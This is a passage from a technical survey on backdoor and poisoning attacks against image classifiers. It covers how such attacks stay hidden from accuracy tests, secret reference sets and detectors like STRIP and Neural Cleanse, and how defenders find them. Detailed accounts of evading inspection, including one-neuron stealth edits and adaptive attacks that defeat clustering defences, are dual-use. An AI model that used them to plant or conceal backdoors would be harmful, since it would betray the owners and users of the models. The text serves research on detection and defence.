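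A limit can apply to the average change or to the largest change. Suppose the change on each input is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the average over 10,000 inputs may not exceed δ = 0.001. The attacker may then change every output by 0.001, which is negligible, or reverse ten of them completely. Those ten reversals would matter a great deal to the owner of a sign reader if all ten inputs were photographs of the same crossing. Limiting the largest change to 0.001 rules this out, at least for photographs in the reference set.

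### Holding each output in place

Backdoor papers usually report clean accuracy and leave it there. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, which appeared at ICLR in 2022, object that a poisoned network can keep its accuracy and still behave differently on individual inputs. They therefore limit the change in the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. If sᵢ is the logit for class i, the probability of that class is

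pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Their method, logit anchoring, adds a penalty for the squared changes on clean inputs, summed over the classes:

(s₁* − s₁)² + (s₂* − s₂)² + …

This penalty, the sum of squared changes in the logits, limits how far the poisoned network's behaviour moves from the original's. For small changes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two networks' class probabilities is at most about half this sum, so keeping the logits close to their original values also keeps the probabilities close. The reverse isn't true. Adding 5 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network produces a penalty of 250 but changes no probability, so someone who sees only the probabilities couldn't detect it.

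The experiments started from an honest CIFAR-10 network with 94.72% accuracy. In one setting the attacker had only 640 clean images, and in the others it had the full training set. The last column gives the correlation between the two networks' successes and failures on individual images, where 1 means that they classify exactly the same images correctly.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | KL divergence from original | Correlation with original |
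|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 images, ordinary backdoor | 93.58% | 97.63% | 0.071 | 0.697 |
| 640 images, anchored | 94.41% | 97.28% | 0.014 | 0.859 |
| All images, ordinary backdoor | 94.79% | 99.35% | 0.051 | 0.739 |
| All images, anchored | 94.93% | 99.32% | 0.023 | 0.822 |
| All images, new network trained from scratch | 94.74% | 99.57% | 0.193 | 0.547 |

The network trained from scratch has almost the same accuracy as the original (0.02 points higher), but its KL divergence from the original is the largest of the five, nearly fourteen times that of the anchored network in the second row. The anchored network lost 0.31 points of accuracy but stayed closest to the original on individual images. A tester who compared only accuracy would therefore take the network trained from scratch for the closer copy of the two, even though its outputs differ more from the original's.

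Anchoring doesn't always prevent a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. With 640 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, clean accuracy fell from 66.27% to 53.39% with an ordinary backdoor and to 55.42% with an anchored one. An acceptance test would catch the anchored model's 11-point loss. Too strong an anchoring penalty also lowers the attack success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also report a "Jensen-Shannon divergence", but they compute it as the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from papers that use the standard definition. The standard quantity can't exceed about 0.69 nats, while some of their values reach 1.6.

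The last row of the table can be explained without the backdoor, because retraining alone produces a different network.

### How often honest networks disagree

Engineers call this disagreement "churn". *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can disrupt systems built around an earlier model without improving accuracy. To measure it, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same design ten times on the same data and compared the resulting networks in pairs.

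| Image collection | Error rate | Disagreement between two honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

Most of the disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10 is over images that are hard to classify. Another run gave a different answer on 54% of the images that one network got wrong, compared with 2.6% of those it got right.

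The causes of this disagreement are hard to remove. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. In a separate test with a smaller network, fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement from about 8% to 6%, while fixing the order alone had almost no effect. Fixing both gave identical networks on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which most people use for training, 3.7% disagreement remained because their arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. A supplier who honestly repeats the training with the same data and settings may therefore be unable to reproduce the original network.

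The first three rows of the table suggest that, as a rule of thumb, two honest runs disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When the two runs used the same training data, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

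Jiang and colleagues also explain why this might happen. If we train many networks and record the share that call each image a cat, those shares are calibrated when, among the images that 70% of the networks call a cat, 70% really are cats. The true label then behaves statistically like the answer of one more network, so two networks disagree with each other as often as one network is wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that this kind of calibration implies the rule on average, but they do not explain why training produces calibration. The rule also does not hold in the ImageNet and iNaturalist rows, where disagreement is about a third lower than the error rate.

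A tester therefore needs to know what the comparison is with. If the supplier claims to have delivered an exact copy of a known network, the honest disagreement rate is essentially zero and any changed answer calls for an explanation. If the only comparison is an independently trained network, several per cent is normal. The ten or so answers that Pang's attack changed on CIFAR-10 would vanish among roughly 500 innocent differences. (A supplier who claims to have trained from scratch, but whose network disagrees with a public one on 0.1% of images, has a different question to answer.)

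Comparing probabilities instead of answers requires a separate baseline. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compute a version of churn from the probabilities and get 35%, more than twice the rate for answers. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) also finds that networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions. It compares the networks' confidence levels before they are converted into answers.

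The baseline also depends on the data used to measure it. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeated its measurements on three different splits into training and test data. On BACE, a collection of drug-like molecules, the disagreement rate for one method varied by 5.6 percentage points between splits. The difference between two methods on the same split varied less, by at most 3.9 points. A tester should therefore measure honest disagreement on the same reference set used to test the suspicious network, rather than rely on a figure from a paper.

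### What a test on 10,000 inputs can show

Even a fixed network scores a little differently on different samples of images. If its true accuracy is p and the test has N images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

At 94.7% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, or 22 images. When two networks are tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. A drop of 0.2 points is well within that, so it is not evidence of tampering or evidence that the tampering was harmless.

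Testing both networks on the same images measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely, because an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends the paired comparison wherever feasible. The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers. Only images that exactly one network classifies correctly affect the difference, and the standard error of the difference, counted in images, is roughly the square root of the number of such images.

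| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop | Standard error | Drop divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 images | 4.5 images | 4.5 |
| 320 | 300 | 20 images | 25 images | 0.8 |

Both rows show the same 0.2-point drop. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual convention that a ratio above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The first drop is clearly real, but the second could easily be due to chance. A tester who sees only two accuracy figures can't tell these cases apart, which is another reason to ask for the individual answers.

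A real drop in accuracy still doesn't prove an attack, because retraining without poisoning also changes the score. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with an average accuracy of 94.42%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so it is ordinary for a retrained network to score 0.2 points lower.

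Most of that spread comes from the particular test images, not from the quality of the networks. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy over all such images is about twenty times smaller than the variance on the test set, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. A gap of 0.2 points between two honest runs of the same training program would therefore be unusual on a very large reference set, but it isn't unusual on 10,000 images.

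Suppose the tester finds no disagreement at all. If the two networks really differ on a share r of natural inputs, the chance of seeing no difference in N random ones is

(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN)

The probability of seeing no differences in N test inputs falls to 5% when rN is about 3, where r is the true disagreement rate. If 10,000 inputs show no differences, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A service handling a million images daily could still give 300 changed answers a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million inputs with no differences. The limit is also looser for any small group of inputs. If only 100 of the 10,000 images show a rare sign, the disagreement rate on that sign could be as high as 3%.

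The 0.03% limit holds only for inputs from the same source as the reference set. An acceptance test that finds no disagreements on ordinary images gives no information about a trigger that never occurs naturally, however many such images the tester adds.

### Keeping the reference set secret

An attacker who knows the reference set can fit the network to it. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that retraining makes this easy when the attacker can alter a large part of the network, particularly if that part has more adjustable weights than the set has inputs. Keeping the set secret is an obvious precaution, and they asked how well it works against someone who can edit the network, perhaps a disgruntled member of the development team, but has never seen the set.

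The owner in their scenario stores the original network's outputs on a secret set of inputs and checks from time to time that the network still reproduces them. With the symbols changed to match those used here, the attack succeeds if

|f*(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the secret set

|f*(t) − f(t)| ≥ τ for the trigger t

where f is a single output, such as the score for "speed limit", and τ is large enough to change the answer. The trigger in this work is one complete input that the attacker chooses, not a pattern to add to other inputs. And δ now limits the largest change on the secret set, which is the strictest of the four versions above. Correct labels play no part in the definition.

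Tyukin and his co-authors show that altering one neuron can be enough for the attack, and that δ can be exactly zero with a common type of neuron. The owner would then see the same outputs as before on the secret set, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Why one neuron can be enough

A network layer represents each input as n activations, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A common type of neuron divides this space with a flat boundary, outputting zero on one side and a nonzero value on the other. If every secret test input falls on the zero side and the trigger falls on the other, the altered neuron passes the test.

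In two or three dimensions, a boundary that isolates one point from thousands of others is hard to find. In many dimensions it is hard to miss. Scale the space so that the secret inputs all lie in a ball of radius 1, and let the attacker pick the trigger's position at random inside it. Each secret input spoils the attack only if the trigger lands in a certain smaller ball, with a radius of at most 1/(2γ). Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how tightly the boundary hugs the trigger. The volume of a ball grows with the nth power of its radius, so the smaller ball takes up a share of at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ. For M secret inputs, the shares add up at worst, and

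probability of success ≥ 1 − M × (1/(2γ))ⁿ

With γ = 0.9, the smaller radius is about 0.56. Against 10,000 secret inputs, the formula gives:

| Dimensions, n | Share of triggers that one secret input can spoil | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 357 | None |
| 20 | 1 in 127,000 | 92.2% |
| 30 | 1 in 46 million | 99.98% |
| 50 | 1 in 5.8 trillion | Over 99.9999% |

The chance in this calculation comes from the attacker's random choice, not from the secret set. The bound holds for any set chosen without knowledge of the trigger, so selecting test inputs more cleverly or replacing them regularly doesn't help the owner. With 50 dimensions, an owner who tested 10,000 fresh inputs every day for ten years, or 36.5 million in total, would still have at most about a six in a million chance of catching the attack.

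The calculation leaves out a practical difficulty, which is that the attacker needs an actual image whose activations land on the chosen point. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, deal with this in a longer analysis. If the attacker can hit the point exactly, they show that the chance of success can be pushed as close to 1 as desired in any fixed number of dimensions, though at the price of larger weights. If the attacker misses, the guarantee weakens quickly. These are their figures for 2,500 secret inputs and 200 dimensions:

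| Size of the miss, relative to the intended distance | Guarantee for any secret set | Guarantee for randomly drawn, well-spread secret inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | None | 88.6% |
| 20% | None | 14.8% |

"None" means that the formula promises nothing, not that the attack fails.

The alarming figures in the right-hand column depend on the strong assumption that the secret inputs' activations are spread through all 200 dimensions without clustering anywhere. Real activations often cluster. In the CIFAR-10 network that Tyukin and colleagues attacked, an average image activated only about 9 of the 128 neurons in the relevant layer.

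Both columns also assume that the attacker knows roughly how widely the secret inputs are spread. This is a mild assumption, since a small sample of similar images gives a good estimate. A more demanding assumption is that suitable images exist for points all around a sphere in this space. Where a network can't produce certain combinations of activations, the analysis can use only the directions that small changes to an image can reach, which lowers the effective dimension.

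### Experiments and safeguards

The experiments tested this on small networks. An attack counted as successful only if the new neuron did not activate on any secret image, which is stricter than requiring the model's answers to stay the same.

| Network | Secret images | Change to the network | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | One neuron added | 13 of 20 |
| MNIST | 2,475 | One neuron added | 20 of 20 |
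| MNIST | 2,475 | One neuron replaced | 17 of 20 |

With only 20 attempts, the CIFAR-10 result is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. Even so, the attack did much better than its theoretical bound, since in nine dimensions the simple formula above gives no guarantee of success against 1,000 secret images. Tyukin and colleagues say their bounds may be conservative.

Dimension also affected the attack's success in practice. When Tyukin and colleagues restricted the MNIST attack to fewer dimensions, successes fell to 10 of 20 with an added neuron and 8 of 20 with a replaced one. Letting the trigger's activations move twice as far from those of an ordinary image restored both figures to their earlier levels.

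Adding a neuron changes the network's structure, which anyone can detect by counting the neurons. Replacing an existing neuron avoids this but requires one that the network can do without. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in the attacked layer changed no answers on the secret set, and removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers. On MNIST, the researchers trained 100 networks for each of several layer sizes and removed the least influential neuron from each network. More than 90% of the networks with 400 neurons in the layer gave exactly the same answers as before, as did more than 60% of those with only 10.

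A person may notice a trigger that the owner's test misses. The researchers judged the CIFAR-10 triggers very similar to ordinary images, but the MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from the digits they started from. The experiments also did not round pixel values to whole levels, and nobody checked how much rounding would weaken the attack.

Tyukin and colleagues propose four safeguards:

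- **Narrower layers.** The owner converts wide layers into a deeper, narrower network that computes the same thing, which reduces the number of dimensions.
- **Pruning.** Removing redundant neurons leaves fewer places to hide a replacement.
- **Costlier triggers.** Hiding or randomising the network's gradients makes a precise trigger harder to find.
- **Hashing.** The owner computes a short digital fingerprint of the network and checks that it never changes.

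The experiments give only moderate support to the first two defences. Reducing the number of dimensions halved the success rate on MNIST but didn't stop the attack, and most networks with a layer of just 10 neurons still had a neuron they could do without. Making triggers harder to compute is an even weaker defence because, as Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have often found ways around hidden gradients.

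Hashing a network's weights can reveal tampering without test inputs, because any change to the weights alters the hash, even if the new neuron rarely activates. It also takes far less computation than running 10,000 images. But the check requires a trusted original for comparison. An owner who downloads a sound network can use its hash to detect later tampering. If the supplier planted the neuron before delivery, the customer has no clean original, and a matching hash shows only that the network is the one the supplier sent.

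## How the two limits trade against each other

An attacker who tampers with a network and later supplies its input can make small changes to both instead of a large change to one. Pang and colleagues found that a small change to the input can replace a large part of the change to the model's behaviour, and vice versa.

### One problem with two limits

Pang and colleagues write both limits into a single problem. Let x be a target input, y* the answer the attacker wants for it, and L the loss measured against that answer. The attacker tries to

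minimise over f* the average over targets x of [ min over x′ of L(f*, x′, y*) ]

subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for every target, and average over r in R of |f*(r) − f(r)| ≤ δ

This problem resembles Mądry and colleagues' formulation of the defender's problem, but it has an inner minimum instead of an inner maximum because the attacker here chooses both the weights and the perturbation.

The familiar attacks are special cases:

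| Setting | What remains |
|---|---|
| δ = 0, one target | An adversarial example against an unmodified network |
| ε = 0 | Poisoning, with the target inputs left untouched |
| One perturbation shared by all targets, one wanted answer | A backdoor, with the shared perturbation as its trigger |

The first row describes a pure input attack only if the network itself is unchanged. A δ of zero doesn't guarantee this, because it only means that the network's outputs on the reference set haven't changed, and Tyukin and colleagues showed that a tampered network can meet that condition.

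The same gap affects Pang and colleagues' argument that a successful attack must lose either fidelity, by changing the input, or specificity, by changing the model. Changing the model reduces specificity only if it affects other inputs, and in principle an attack could change a network's answer for one photograph and nothing else. The measured loss can also be zero. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports backdoors with an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that it is hard to change a network's answer at a single point without also changing it nearby.

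### Why a small step saves so much

If inputs are points in space, the decision boundary is the surface where the network's answer changes. Suppose a target input lies at a distance h from this boundary. An adversarial attack moves the input across that distance, while poisoning moves the boundary to the input. Because there is a limit to how sharply the boundary can bend, it forms a bulge, and every other input inside the bulge also gets a new answer.

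Pang and colleagues assume that the original boundary is flat and that the bulge is a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from a ball. The ball's radius, r, is the smallest that the network can produce. They also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly through the cap, so the number of changed answers is proportional to its volume. If the attacker moves the target a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs a height of only (1 − z)h instead of h.

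In three dimensions, the volume of a cap is

V = πh²(3r − h) / 3

With r = 10 and h = 1, the cap's volume is 30.4. Moving the input a tenth of the way reduces the cap's height to 0.9 and its volume to 24.7, which is 19% less. Moving it halfway reduces the volume to 7.7, which is 75% less.

As long as the cap is no taller than half the ball, lowering it always reduces its volume by a larger fraction than its height, because this is the same as cutting a slice off its base, where it is widest. For example, removing a tenth of the height removes more than a tenth of the volume. Pang and colleagues prove this relationship for every z between 0 and 1.

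In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to

rᵈ × ∫ sinᵈ(t) dt, with t running from 0 to arccos(1 − h/r)

For a cap that is very shallow compared with the ball, the share of the volume left after a step z is about (1 − z)^((d+1)/2). The exponent grows with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Left after moving 1% of the way | After 10% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 81% | 25% |
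| 10 | 95% | 56% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 77% | 6.8% | 1 in 47 million |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 1 in 5 million | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |

A taller cap loses volume more slowly as the input moves. If the cap is half of a 50-dimensional ball, moving the input a tenth of the way leaves 48% of its volume, compared with 6.8% for a shallow cap.

### Four image collections

Pang and colleagues tested the trade on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions and German traffic signs. In each collection they attacked 1,000 random test images, chose a random wrong answer for each, and measured the side effects on the remaining images. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the wrong answer with at least a required confidence. Poisoning alone had these side effects, as a share of those images:

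| Images | Classes | Accuracy before the attack | Side effects at 75% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.23% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 94.56% | 2.44% | 3.83% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 88.18% | 1.53% | 1.62% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99.12% | 0.25% | 0.27% |

They then measured joint attacks on a scale set by the two pure attacks. An input change of 1 is what the attacker needs against an unmodified network, and a behaviour change of 1 is what poisoning alone causes. On traffic signs, at 90% confidence, an input change of 0.05 cut the behaviour change by more than 48%. On CIFAR-10, accepting a behaviour change of 0.1 reduced the necessary input change by 37%.

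These reductions in side effects are much smaller than the geometry predicts for thousands of dimensions, where an input change of 0.05 should remove nearly all the side effects. The shallow-cap formula fits the traffic-sign result with about 25 dimensions and the CIFAR-10 result with about 4. One possible reason is that real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Another is that real decision boundaries may not bulge like a ball. The geometry gives a good reason to expect an uneven trade, but not a way to predict how uneven it will be for a particular network.

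Measuring side effects on a relative scale also makes some reductions look more important than they are. Halving the side effects on traffic signs preserves about 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than the ordinary variation between CIFAR-10 training runs without an attack. An acceptance test that measured only accuracy would probably have missed the pure poisoning attack as well. The reduction matters more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowers accuracy by 3.83%.

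The input changes can be tiny in absolute terms too. The default limit in these experiments was 8 brightness levels out of 255, so 5% of the maximum is at most 0.4 levels. Rounding to whole levels would erase it. Pang and colleagues report no test with rounded images, so it isn't clear whether a real attacker could use input changes this small.

Combining the two changes can also make an attack stronger. On the skin lesions, the average confidence in the wrong answer was about 0.25 with an input change of 0.2 alone, about 0.4 with a behaviour change of 0.2 alone, and more than 0.8 with both.

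### What separate checks miss

To see how the trade affects detection, Pang and colleagues used three detectors. The first input detector uses networks trained on clean images to pick out inputs that don't fit. The second adds random noise to an input and examines the gap between the classifier's top two classes. The third looks for signs of a tampered model by measuring how abruptly the loss changes around the target input, since a sharp bulge in the boundary should make it change quickly. On the ImageNet subset, at 75% confidence, the detection rates were:

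| Input change, as a share of the maximum | First input detector | Noise-based input detector | Model-anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

As the attacker changes the input more and the model less, the input detectors catch more attacks and the model detector catches fewer. The attacker can look for a balance at which no single detector does well. On CIFAR-10, an input change of 0.23 kept the three detection rates at 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29.

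An inspector who checks only the inputs or only the model can therefore miss an attack that is spread over both. But the ImageNet figures don't show that such an attack gets past an inspector who checks both. Suppose the inspector acts on an alarm from either the first input detector or the model detector, and that the two detectors' misses are independent. Together they would catch 69% of the pure poisoning attacks and 74% of the mixed ones.

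The figures are hard to judge because the paper gives no false alarm rates for these detectors. In the top row, the attacker hasn't changed the image, yet both input detectors flag about one image in six. Some of these flags may be false alarms. The poisoned network may cause others, at least for the noise-based detector, which runs each image through that network.

The model detector examines the network around the target input. A customer checking a newly delivered network doesn't know which input that will be, so they can't run the detector until the attacker's image arrives.

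### Combining the detectors

Pang and colleagues also applied the joint approach to TrojanNN, an existing backdoor attack that fixes its trigger before retraining the network. Adapting the trigger and network to each other strengthened the attack at the same trigger size and transparency. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the attack success rate rose by 39 percentage points. A square trigger of that width covers 16% of the image. Pang and colleagues treat small or transparent triggers as harder for people to see, but they didn't test this on viewers.

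They then tuned the attack against two backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign other images to a given class, and flags a class if that pattern is unusually small. STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones. If the network gives the same answer with high confidence for every blend, the image probably contains a trigger. Both detectors did fairly well against the original attack and much worse against the tuned one. A third detector, ABS, looks for neurons that respond strongly to only one class. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to 40% when the trigger was large. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the detectors.

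As a countermeasure, Pang and colleagues combined Neural Cleanse and STRIP:

1. Neural Cleanse recovers a suspected trigger from the network.
2. The inspector adds this trigger to a clean image.
3. The inspector blends that image with the incoming one in varying proportions and records how uncertain the network is each time.

The uncertainty depends on the proportions of the blend if the incoming image is clean, but hardly varies if that image also contains a trigger, because one trigger or the other then dominates every blend.

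The combination improved detection of the tuned attack slightly, by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the smallest gains for small triggers. Against the original TrojanNN attack, it did worse than STRIP alone. Pooling evidence from the input and the model is still a sound idea, but this method uses the recovered trigger only to help judge the input. Pang and colleagues suggest that a single measure of robustness covering both kinds of change could be a starting point for better defences.

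### Later tests of the trade

The same group compared eight backdoor attacks in a larger study, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, which they later expanded. Every attack showed the uneven trade between success rate and clean accuracy, and the joint attack showed it most strongly. The study also makes clear how much the joint attack's stealth depends on the check. This table compares it on CIFAR-10 with a plain backdoor of the BadNets type, which uses a fixed trigger:

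| Check or defence | Fixed trigger | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse score (above 2 is suspicious) | 3.08 | 1.66 |
| TABOR score (a variant of Neural Cleanse) | 3.26 | 1.89 |
| ABS score | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Triggered images caught by STRIP, with 5% false alarms | 7% | 99% |
| Attack success after pruning rarely used neurons and retraining | 10.4% | 73.1% |
| Attack success after retraining on adversarial examples | 10.1% | 10.3% |

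The joint attack stays below the alarm level of two model inspectors that catch the fixed trigger, but STRIP catches nearly all its triggered images because the trigger still dominates the model's prediction when those images are blended with others. The attack in the earlier paper had been tuned against STRIP, so it probably evaded STRIP because of the tuning and not the joint approach.

The last row also conflicts with the earlier paper's conclusion that retraining on adversarial examples is generally ineffective against joint attacks. In that paper's skin-lesion test, the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time after such retraining, while an ordinary input attack with a limit 30 times larger succeeded less than 40% of the time. The two tests aren't equivalent, since the earlier one targeted single images and *TrojanZoo* used a trigger. The defence in *TrojanZoo* also reduced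 clean accuracy by about 11 points.

All these experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards, but recent attacks apply the idea to other kinds of model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) first finds a trigger that already moves the network's features towards the attacker's target, so the network needs less alteration afterwards. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also optimises the trigger before the model, in networks that match images with text. *TooBad* (2026) takes the same approach with image generators and reports that a well-chosen trigger reduces both the training time and the amount of poisoned data. These papers mostly measure the saving in changes to the weights or the training data, which isn't the same as a smaller δ.

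The picture of a bulge beside the target input only partly fits backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran ordinary input attacks on poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, counting any wrong answer as a success. The attacks caused many errors but didn't favour the backdoor's class, because the region the trigger reaches isn't near most inputs. A network can therefore have a backdoor even if probing it with small perturbations reveals nothing unusual about any class.

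Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor attack can stay hidden from several kinds of inspector at once. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, they ran 12 existing attacks against nine defences that prune or retrain a network. On CIFAR-10, each attack's success rate fell below 60% against at least one defence. Attacks with invisible triggers often did worse than those with visible ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that a fainter trigger needs a stronger response inside the network, which would be another trade of the kind Pang and colleagues describe. They also designed an attack that limits changes to the weights as well as to the input. With 5% of the training data poisoned and a trigger of at most 8 levels, it kept a success rate of at least 80% against all nine defences.

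## Traces inside the model

BppAttack is a backdoor whose trigger slightly coarsens an image's colours. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changes colour values by at most about 5 levels out of 255, well within the usual budget of 8. A network with the backdoor scores 94.4% on clean images, compared with 94.7% for one without it, and retraining alone could explain the difference. But the triggered images form a separate cluster in the network's activations. These figures come from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, an October 2026 study by Behrad Tajalli and colleagues that measured the traces backdoors leave in inputs, activations and weights.

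The perturbation budget limits a network's inputs and the behavioural bound limits its outputs on the reference set, but neither restricts its internal activations or weights. Many different sets of weights give the same answers on a reference set, and in some of them a few neurons do little except respond to the trigger. The weights have to encode the hidden rule, and the network's response to the trigger has to outweigh its response to the rest of the image. An inspector with white-box access can therefore look for triggered inputs whose activations form a separate cluster, or for a few weights that produce most of the backdoor behaviour.

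### Triggered inputs that cluster apart

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave the best-known early method for finding such clusters. Suppose a training set has 5,000 images labelled "bird", and an attacker adds 250 planes that carry a small mark and the same label. The inspector then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspicious data and record the activations r(x) in a late layer for every image x labelled "bird".
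2. Subtract the average, r̄, and find the direction v along which the activations vary most.
3. Give each image the score ((r(x) − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method works because the mark alone predicts the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it. In one experiment with planes labelled as birds, the poisoned images moved the average activation, a vector of length 79, by only about 6. But they raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered test images. After the removal step, the error rate on triggered images was often within one percentage point of that of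 a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. Let ρ be the share of poisoned images, σ² a limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and μ_C and μ_P the average activations of the clean and poisoned images. If

‖μ_P − μ_C‖² ≥ 6σ² / ρ

then some threshold on the distance along v puts less than a share ρ of either group on the wrong side. With 5% of the images poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find. The guarantee also permits nearly as many false alarms as there are poisoned images.

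Tran and colleagues called this signature a property of "all known backdoor attacks". A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented an exception. In its test, the detection method was applied to 800 images of one class, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged 135 as suspect. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the search was limited to the class that contained the poisoned images.

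Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, looked into the disagreement. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A value near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. Qi and colleagues tested six existing attacks with 150 poisoned images each, and all six produced visible clusters. They then designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that weaken the link between trigger and label during training, so the network must also rely on the rest of the image. The table compares these two with three of the existing attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE is a later, stronger method related to the 2018 method.

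| Attack | Attack success rate | Silhouette score | Poisoned images removed, 2018 method | Removed, activation clustering | Removed, SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label attack | 93.6% | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
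| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Triggered inputs usually separate from clean ones in a model's activations, but this separation isn't inevitable. An individual defence can also miss poisoned images that another detects. In the Blend row, activation clustering removed none of the poisoned images, while SPECTRE found nearly all of them in the same kind of activations.

Reducing the separation weakens the attack. In Adap-Blend without its main countermeasure, the trigger worked on 89.0% of images, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images. With the countermeasure at three times its usual strength, SPECTRE removed none, but the trigger worked on only 56.5% of images. Both attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. Even with 150, the poisoned and clean images still had different distributions when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which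 images were poisoned to draw the best dividing line.

Whether poisoned images stand out from clean ones also depends on which layer is inspected. *FLARE* (2024) reports that BadNets images separate in the early and middle layers, but the separation fades in deeper layers when the attack uses a different target for each class. With WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the image, most layers show no clear separation when each class has a different target. An inspector who checks only one layer can therefore miss a cluster that is easy to see in another.

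### A few channels that carry the backdoor

In a convolutional network, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Two measures describe how a backdoor may depend on particular channels. Trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added:

TAC(k) = average over clean images x of ‖aₖ(x with trigger) − aₖ(x)‖₂

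where aₖ is the output of channel k. UCLC, the upper bound on a channel's Lipschitz constant, limits how much the channel's output can change for each unit of change in its input. TAC requires the trigger, but anyone who has the weights can calculate UCLC.

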